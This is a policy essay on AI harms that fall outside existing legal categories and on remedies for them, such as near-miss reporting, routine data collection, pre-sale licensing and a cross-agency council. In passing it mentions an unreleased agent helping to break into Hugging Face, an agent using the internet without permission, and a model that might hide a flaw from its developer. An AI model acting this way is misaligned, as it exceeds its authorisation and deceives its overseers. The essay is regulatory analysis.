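Software has blurred this distinction. In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels allege that the hotels sent private price and occupancy data to a program called Rainmaker and charged the room rates it suggested 90 per cent of the time. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the software company as the hub and the hotels as the spokes. The guests must show a "rim", meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The trial court found no rim and dismissed the case.

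On 29 July 2026 the appeals court revived the antitrust claims against the casino hotels. The judges looked for "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or conduct that makes sense only if rivals cooperate, because hotels responding separately to the same market can also end up with similar prices. According to Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*, the guests alleged that rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell. Raising rates as rooms emptied would be odd for a casino, which earns much of its money from guests who gamble.

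Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes that several trial courts had dismissed similar claims. The Ninth Circuit had also rejected a Las Vegas suit over the same software in August 2025. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential conflict between the Third and Ninth Circuits. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim and did not allege that the software company pooled the hotels' confidential data. Holland & Knight (2026) read the Third Circuit's ruling as accepting that plaintiffs must allege such pooling.

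Antitrust law can cover competitors who share a pricing program that pools their data. The Department of Justice (2024) argued in the Atlantic City case that an agreement can be tacit and that competitors may not hand their pricing to a common entity. But two sellers who each run their own AI agent share no common entity and do not pool their data.

Economists have long known how such sellers might keep prices high. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them $10 and which buyers will pay $20 for. They sell ten a day between them. If both charge $20, each makes $50 a day. A shop that cuts its price by a cent takes all ten sales and makes almost $100, but if its rival then drops to $10 for good, neither makes a profit again. If a shop values each day's profit at a fraction *d* of the previous day's, keeping the price high is worth 50 + 50*d* + 50*d*² and so on, which adds up to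 50/(1 − *d*). This exceeds 100 whenever *d* is more than one half. Sellers this patient can therefore keep prices high without communicating.

Whether language model agents keep prices high can depend on how they are set up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated two sellers of identical goods. Conventional pricing algorithms, which learn only from results, ended near the competitive price in 25 of 28 pairings. Language model agents that named a price every round, after seeing the raw history of their rival's prices, could keep prices high when they played each other. Those that saw summaries of their own profits, and chose a range of prices to use for 25 rounds at a time, drifted towards cost.

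Sellers in real markets will use different agents, which might disrupt collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* and similar work are mostly motivated by the concern that high prices can emerge without any human design, but *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether coordination survives when the agents differ, for instance in patience. Differences don't always help buyers, however. In some of the markets with different agents that Bichler and colleagues studied, one agent held a high price and the other learned to price just below it, so both prices stayed above cost.

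The missing element is an agreement, and there is good reason to require one. A shopkeeper may lawfully decide against a price cut because it would start a price war, and a judge could hardly order the shopkeeper to forget that. With AI agents, a regulator could at least regulate what the agent sees and how often it sets a price. For this reason, Bichler and colleagues conclude that inspecting an agent's prompt and underlying model is not enough.

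New law has so far focused on shared software. California, New York and Connecticut have passed laws on pricing algorithms, according to LexBlog's *2025 Antitrust Round Up* (2026). California's law forbids using a common algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing someone into adopting its prices, so it seems not to cover sellers who run separate agents and coerce nobody. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed to a proposed federal settlement that would limit its use of competitors' recent data. Patterson Belknap adds that RealPage would have a court-approved monitor, and that neither side treats the settlement as an admission.

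New York went further by forbidding landlords to set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". On 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked that provision. According to Devlin (2026), *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech and called the decision a "close call". The state has asked her to reconsider, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. If her view prevails, a law meant to supply the missing element could fail because price recommendations also count as protected speech, as a chatbot's replies may. An agent that sets prices itself, rather than recommending them, would be harder to describe as speaking.

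Prices are at least visible, so economists could compare them before and after sellers adopt agents, and would probably notice a rise before any customer did. The FTC has questioned Delta, Uber, Target and others about using personal data to set individual prices, according to Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing*. Pricing agents raise a different problem, but the commission could ask firms that use them similar questions.

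### Agents from different developers

AI systems can cause harm through their interactions even when none of them malfunctions, as with pricing. For other harms of this kind, the nearest category is the EU's "serious incident". *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, which applied to the Hugging Face break-in.

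Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 leaves a gap because it assumes one system, one occurrence and one cause. They cite Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to each other and share prices briefly lost almost a trillion dollars. In simulations of shared fisheries and pastures, interactions between language models led them to use up the resource faster.

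Two of the other examples are less convincing. In one, a state-linked group split a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude, and in the other, a Russian network planted propaganda that several models repeated. People intended the harm in both cases, so there is a culprit to pursue under existing law, though catching one may be hard.

The Act is also broader than the criticism implies. It covers an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to harm, so an indirect chain of causes need not rule out a report. The difficulty is whether the event counts as an incident. According to DLA Piper (2025), the draft describes an incident as, roughly, an unplanned deviation in how an AI system performs. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent each follow their instructions but together cancel an order for a vital drug. Neither has deviated from its normal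 performance, so each provider could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

The timetable and the division of responsibility add to the problem. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Until then, the reporting duty may apply to few systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office alone will supervise systems whose provider also built the underlying model. National authorities will generally supervise the rest. If one agent falls in each group, reports about them could go to different offices.

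The victim would probably notice first, as the hospital would when the drug ran out. The victim might then blame the wrong cause, because each developer's logs would contain only its own side of the interaction. A stock exchange, by contrast, records everyone's trades.

### Models that never leave the developer

Developers use their own models before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Product law and Article 73 mostly cover things that a company has put on the market, so neither fits a model like the OpenAI prototype that helped to attack Hugging Face. Even Curl and Rozenshtein's list includes only harms from using AI, not harms from making it.

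The break-ins came to light because the agents touched other people's computers, but a failure that stays inside the company would have no outside victim. Suppose a developer has a model write safety tests for its successor, and the tests miss a serious flaw. If the model made an ordinary mistake, no law requires anyone to report it. If the model hid the flaw on purpose, that might count as a critical safety incident under the state reporting laws, which cover some deception of the developer. Outsiders could not tell which had happened, and the developer might not know either.

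A developer's staff may not sort this out promptly. At OpenAI, the people who investigated its server crash in July did not know what another team had seen in May.

The law comes closer to covering this risk than it does most of the others. The state laws and the EU's rules for the most powerful models cover some of what happens inside the developer. Officials in Brussels and California have shown that they want these cases, but they lack a way to learn of a failure that the developer has overlooked or would prefer not to report.

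### Harm too slow to report

A person who asks an AI system for advice on every decision may gradually lose the habit of deciding for themselves, and someone who talks to a companion app every evening may stop calling friends. No single conversation causes the harm, so there is no incident to report and no date of injury.

Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, lists the erosion of autonomy as one of four main types of harm from algorithms, along with harm to privacy, equality and safety. Lu argues that a hundred manipulations can shape a person's choices even if each one alone is harmless. Victims don't know it is happening, regulators don't foresee it and companies have little incentive to stop it. Lu compares American, European and Japanese rules and finds that the rules overlook some of these harms or fail to consider how the harms add up. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*,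 says the incentive is weak because AI companies don't bear the consequences of harm spread across society. Kolt also cites research in which more powerful models were more likely to reinforce users' own preferences.

The FTC's category of unfair practices is the closest fit for the possible harm of people spending their evenings with a chatbot. It is a catch-all, so it should suit new harms, but somebody still has to show a substantial injury. That is hard because people usually choose to spend their time this way, and some of them may be less lonely for it. To find out whether the app harms people, researchers would need to follow similar people with and without it for years, and by then most people might be using one. But an agency that acted earlier, based on an official's view of how others should spend their time, would deserve criticism.

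Lu's evidence has a similar weakness. Many of the examples come from social media, and Lu cites an opinion article for the claim that these harms contributed to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Harm this diffuse is easier to assert than to measure, so agencies may miss it, but claims about the risk also call for caution.

Existing laws on AI companions were written in response to deaths, and their rules on suicidal users don't help someone who is only seeing fewer people each year. New York's reminder that the user is talking to a machine comes closer to addressing this. Teachers, doctors and families might notice the change first, but each would see it in only a few people. The first solid evidence would probably come from a long-running survey or a whistleblower. Lu observes that the effects of Meta's algorithms stayed mostly invisible until an insider disclosed them.

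### One model, many firms

The last risk has a close precedent in finance. Firms that rely on the same AI model could fail together, much as the mortgage securities that bond insurers had covered all lost value together. If a model misses a certain kind of forged invoice, a fraudster who discovers this can use such forgeries against every company that checks its invoices with that model.

This has already happened on a small scale, when hacking tests run by the same outside firm led to both the Google and Anthropic break-ins. The pattern is the same, although the common cause was a supplier rather than a model.

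Negligence is the nearest category for harm caused by many firms depending on the same AI model, but it requires carelessness, and the firms using the model were not careless. Choosing a popular, well-tested model is what a careful company would do, so each firm's choice becomes easier to defend as more firms make it. The developer might be at fault, but negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses. Each firm also sees only its own risk, while the developer knows how many customers use its model.

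Insurers have a reason to add up the risks, because they would receive all the claims at once. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that Great American, W.R. Berkley and AIG are looking to exclude AI liabilities that arise from systemic risks. This suggests that insurers take these risks seriously, but if they succeed in excluding them, they will have less reason to monitor them.

Kolt borrows the term "black swan" for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 recession. Many firms' reliance on one model fits this description only partly, because officials could count the firms that depend on the model even though nobody can predict the day it will fail. If an agency had not counted them beforehand, it would be too late to start once the model failed and the problem became obvious to everyone at the same time.

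### A ranking, and what would show it wrong

The table ranks the five risks by how likely agencies are to miss them until the damage is public, not by how much damage they might do.

| Rank | Risk | Nearest category | Missing element | Who would notice first | Signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Slow loss of autonomy or social ties | Unfair practice | An injury somebody can date and prove | Researchers with long-running surveys | 4 |
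| 2 | Failures in models used only by the developer | Critical safety incident | A sale, or an injured outsider | The developer's staff | 3 |
| 3 | Harm between agents of different developers | Serious incident | A malfunction in one system | The victim, without knowing the cause | 3 |
| 4 | Many firms failing together | Negligence | A careless firm | Insurers beforehand, everyone afterwards | 2½ |
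| 5 | Pricing agents that keep prices high | Price-fixing | An agreement | Economists with price data | 2½ |

Slow erosion scores at least partly on every sign. It lacks a required legal element, its harm is spread thinly, and the new laws respond to deaths. It gets half scores on two signs because agencies have shown limited interest and outsiders could only partly reconstruct the usage data that developers hold.

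Internal failures and harm between agents have the same score, but internal failures rank higher because the developer may be the only party that can see them. In every earlier case where only one party could see the harm, officials missed at least some of it. Harm between agents ranks lower because it usually has a victim who will complain. Pricing comes last because the agencies already want to pursue it and prices are public, although the missing agreement is the hardest of the five elements to replace.

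The ranking rests on rough scores, and changing any one of them by half a point could swap two adjacent risks. Slow erosion's first place is the least certain, because it depends partly on the sign with the least support from earlier cases. If an agency restricted a companion app based on survey evidence, before any scandal or lawsuit, that would count against ranking slow erosion first. So would good studies that followed users for years and found no loss of friendships or independence, because there would then be no harm for existing categories to miss.

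The ranking of internal failures can be checked soonest, because all three state reporting laws will be in force from the start of 2027. If officials then learn of several internal failures from developers' reports before journalists do, ranking them second is too high. If no reports appear, either nothing went wrong or nobody reported it, and it would take a later leak or an outside search of the logs to find out which.

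Pricing by AI agents should rank much higher if economists find that separate agents have kept prices up in an ordinary consumer market for at least a year without any competition authority opening an inquiry. The test for shared models is whether any regulator can list the firms that depend on a model before that model fails.

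## How can an agency see a harm that has no category yet?

In May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an AI agent using the internet without permission. No regulator is known to have heard about it at the time. Nobody had been hurt, and no reporting law clearly covered the event. Governments have tried several ways to learn about such events early, mostly in other industries. They can make people report surprises, collect routine data before deciding what it means, require approval before a product is sold, or set up a body that looks for problems across several agencies' areas.

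### Reporting surprises before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event is likely to change what officials understand about the risks. An event could qualify if it was unexpected, showed advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Deception of the developer would still count, but a developer could no longer avoid reporting by arguing that no deception had occurred. An agency could adjust the list by rule, since a surprising event may be well understood a year later.

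The May sighting would have met this test, though officials reading the report might have missed the danger, as OpenAI's managers did.

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "near misses" to mean events that could have done harm but did not. It cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18 per cent did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. If those proportions held for AI, a law that covered only serious injuries would leave out almost all the evidence.

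American aviation has the best-known scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but it had NASA run the system, and NASA has no power to punish the people who report. NASA removes the reporter's identity, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use a report to take action against the person who sent it. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. According to Wei and Heim, the reports revealed hazards that no other source had.

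The railways copied the design with much less success. NASA runs their scheme too, but only 23 of 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join. The developers compete fiercely, guard technical information and have almost no labour unions, and unions helped to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. This is a strong objection to a voluntary scheme for companies, but there are only a few frontier developers, so Congress could require all of them to take part. It could also let their engineers report directly, as pilots do. The team that saw the agent in May would then have had somewhere to send its observation.

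Researchers disagree about how broad a compulsory reporting duty should be. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommended starting with a short list of severe events and widening it as the agency gained experience. Anyone could report milder events voluntarily. They worry that a broad duty would bury the few important reports under trivial ones. Arnold and Llerena would start with a broader duty but require less information in each report, and keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

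Gailmard and colleagues point out that the Food and Drug Administration's reports on drugs and medical devices reveal risks that nobody specified in advance. Manufacturers must report serious reactions and malfunctions, whatever the cause. The same trigger would have missed the AI break-ins, because they injured nobody. A short list of reportable events could still work if it included any unauthorised entry into an outsider's systems and any escape from a test environment. Unauthorised entries, at least, seem rare enough for officials to read every report.

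The power to adjust the list matters because companies learn what it leaves out. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their laws on reporting data breaches, since a thief cannot read it without the key. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari, who found that companies then did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Complaints are only a rough measure of harm, but the result suggests that companies take more care when they expect to report breaches.

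Reporting can also discourage candid tests. Wei and Heim say few schemes work well for both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because a company that fears a fine will keep quiet. They suggest a separate scheme for each purpose. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum standards for risk assessments and let companies combine their findings in periodic, anonymous reports. Anonymity would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, because anyone in the industry could guess which of a handful of companies had tested a particular model.

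Confidentiality rules can also be too strict. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about developers' internal use of models, even though federal officials may be the only people able to act on it.

### Collecting data first and classifying later

Somebody has to recognise an incident before they can report it. Under routine reporting, companies instead send officials the same facts about everything they do, and officials decide later which facts matter. Congress adopted this approach for swaps in 2010, and traders now have to report each one to a central repository, whether or not it looks dangerous.

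At first the CFTC could not make much use of the data. In 2013 Scott O'Malia, one of its commissioners, said his staff could not find the "London Whale" in it. That was the nickname of a JPMorgan trader whose positions in credit derivatives had cost the bank about $6 billion the year before. O'Malia blamed the agency for not telling companies what format to use.

In March 2021 Archegos, a private investment firm, collapsed and cost its banks more than $10 billion. It had used swaps on individual companies' shares to bet heavily on a few companies through several banks at once. Each bank knew about its own contracts but not the total. The SEC oversees these swaps, but it did not begin collecting reports on them until that November. Earlier reports could have shown the total, though someone would still have had to add it up.

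*License to Deal*, a 2012 paper by the law professor Saule Omarova, contrasts American and European rules on chemicals. Under the American law at the time, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical was dangerous enough before it could demand test data, but it needed the data to show the danger. Companies therefore had a reason not to test, which one scholar called "strategic ignorance". The reporting duties in the state AI laws are circular in much the same way.

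The EU reversed the order in 2006 with a regulation called REACH. A company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its risks, and larger quantities require more tests. Estimates of the number of substances covered ranged from 30,000 to 68,000, and only about 1,400 of them, or 2 to 5 per cent, seemed likely to need official permission. Estimates of the direct cost to industry ranged from €2.3 billion to €5.2 billion, and by one estimate the tests would use 54 million animals.

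Weight is a crude guide to how dangerous a chemical is, as computing power is for an AI model. But a crude threshold does less damage when it determines only who must send data than when it determines what a company may sell.

One bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would apply the data-first idea to AI. According to Representative Whitesides's office, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. Officials could follow the trend without first deciding whether any particular advance was an incident. Such tracking would help most with failures inside AI developers, which may never produce a victim who complains.

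### Approval before sale

Omarova wanted more than data. She proposed that a financial firm should need a licence for each complex product before selling it, and that the firm should have to pass three tests:

- **Economic purpose.** The product must meet a real business need, and that need must significantly outweigh its use for speculation or for getting around regulation.
- **Institutional capacity.** The firm must be able to manage the product's risks.
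- **Systemic effects.** The product must not make the financial system unacceptably fragile.

A new commission would apply these tests without having to decide whether the product was insurance, a futures contract or a security. The firm would have to prove that its product passes, since it knows the product best and has the strongest reason to hide any faults.

Omarova thought the tests would have stopped a 2007 Goldman Sachs deal called ABACUS, which let the hedge fund Paulson & Co. bet against risky American mortgages. She also doubted that a bank could justify a swap that merely gave a hedge fund the gains and losses on a set of shares, because the fund could borrow money and buy the shares itself. Archegos used swaps of this type nine years after she wrote.

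AIG's credit default swaps would probably have failed the tests too. Most of them existed to let European banks hold less capital, the sort of purpose the first test was meant to exclude, and AIG would have struggled to pass the second.

A company with a genuine risk to hedge might have waited almost a year for a decision, because the commission would have had 90 days to decide and up to three 90-day extensions. American futures exchanges operated under a milder version of this system from 1974 to 2000, and they complained that they were losing business to foreign exchanges and to unregulated swaps. In 1997 the CFTC cut its review to ten days for some contracts and 45 for others, but the exchanges kept lobbying until Congress abolished compulsory approval. Omarova observes that drug approval has survived similar complaints because few people will argue against protecting life, whereas curbing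 speculation had few defenders.

The number of new products is another difficulty. Between spring and December 1997, the exchanges sent the CFTC fifteen new contracts to review. In 2025 they listed about 1,600 new kinds of event contract. Omarova acknowledged that her commission might be overwhelmed and suggested reviewing only the largest products or the most important firms.

She also considered a lighter scheme in which regulators would examine products before sale but could not block them. She doubted it would work, because firms would be less forthcoming with officials who lacked that power.

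A rule that applies only when a product is sold can miss harm that an AI system causes earlier, as when an unreleased prototype helped attack Hugging Face. Chatbots were on sale, so an approval process would have forced someone to ask in advance how a companion app treats a lonely fourteen-year-old. But a short test might have missed a danger that appears only in long conversations.

### A council that looks across agencies

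Congress set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 because no single regulator had been watching the whole financial system. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC, the CFTC and other regulators vote. The council can collect information and recommend new rules to its members. It can also place a nonbank firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the firm's failure could threaten the financial system. This power was meant for future firms like AIG, and it depends on how much danger a firm poses, not on the legal category of its products.

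In 2013 and 2014 the council used the power on four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued and won in 2016. The council released the other three by the end of 2018, which left no company under this supervision. GE Capital had sold much of its business before its release, so the policy may have worked in that case.

The council did better at finding gaps in regulation. In October 2022, it warned that federal regulators had too little power over the trading of crypto tokens that are not securities, and it asked Congress to act. The warning came a month before FTX collapsed, but it was not early, because Terraform had already collapsed. Four years later, Congress had still not settled the matter.

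A single reporting center would be a cheaper way to handle harms that cross agencies' boundaries. The US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the right agency. Gailmard and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI that would send reports to existing agencies and flag incidents that concern more than one of them. This would help victims who have never heard of the responsible agency, but it would help less with a new kind of harm, because the person sorting the reports must still decide where to send them. Australian officials, for example, had OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal but treated it as a report of an ordinary software flaw.

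### Which misses the remedies cure

| Remedy | Agency does not know | Agency has no power | Agency uses the wrong category | Agency has power but does not act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports of surprises | Cures, if the company notices | Gives lawmakers evidence | Helps, if reports describe events fully | Does not cure |
| Routine data | Cures, if staff can read it | Gives lawmakers evidence | Cures, since officials can sort the data again | Does not cure |
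| Approval before sale | Cures for products on sale | Cures for products on sale | Helps, if the tests concern the danger | Helps only while silence means refusal |
| Council | Helps | Can ask for new powers | Helps | Can only apply pressure |

None of the remedies helps if an agency is unwilling to act. Wei and Heim note that regulators may even avoid asking for incident reports that would make them look bad. By Dinallo's account, New York's Insurance Department chose not to use its power over swaps, so better information would not have changed much there.

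Requiring approval comes closest, because a company cannot sell anything until officials say yes. But an official who does not want to regulate can approve everything. The rule can also change so that doing nothing has the same effect as approving, as it did after the 1997 reform, when a futures contract went ahead unless the CFTC objected in time.

When an agency publishes its data, journalists, rivals and legislators can ask about it, which makes inaction harder to hide but does not force the agency to act. The FDA lets outsiders search its reports on drugs. In a separate project, academic researchers investigated cases themselves and found dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and the usual monitoring had missed. Their findings led to warnings and label changes.

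### The federal proposals of late 2026

Early in 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. By the summer the government was in practice approving models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had since permitted a broad launch, and the Center for American Progress regards that permission as formalising government approval. Nobody outside the government could easily tell who was deciding or under what law. In August the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) asked the administration to name the responsible officials and listed several agencies that might be involved.

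*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act relies most on approval. It would require a licence before release, based on tests by independent organisations. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* likewise favours licences based on outside audits. A licence for release would do little about models that developers never release.

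The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, addresses that weakness. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally, and it would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. It best fits the 2026 break-ins because the evaluators might also learn of surprises that a company would not report.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, which she has since revised, focused on information. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it required incident reports within 72 hours and a public register of frontier developers, and three of its four reporting triggers did not require harm. A draft from June had also dropped the harm requirement, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft left out models that deceive their developers.

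All three bills give the main job to one department and focus mainly on advanced models. That would suit failures inside developers, but it would not obviously suit a slow loss of friendships among people who use companion apps, or two ordinary AI agents that together cancel a hospital's order. Those harms involve the responsibilities of several agencies, and a council would be more likely to notice them.

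The regulator's independence would affect whether it used its powers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that under the July text the commerce secretary alone would choose the official in charge, without a Senate vote, though this may have been a drafting oversight. An official who depends on one politician may find it harder to block a model the politician wants released.

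Any of these regulators would also need people who can understand what they receive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that there were not yet methods for evaluating loss of control or a certified profession to apply them. It also warned that Congress might displace state laws before anything was ready to replace them. The December bills avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in place.

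The SAFE AI Act allows 18 months before most of its measures begin, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Even if Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until mid-2028. Hiring them would be expensive. CAISI's predecessor had a budget of $10 million in 2024, and Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was 400 times as large.
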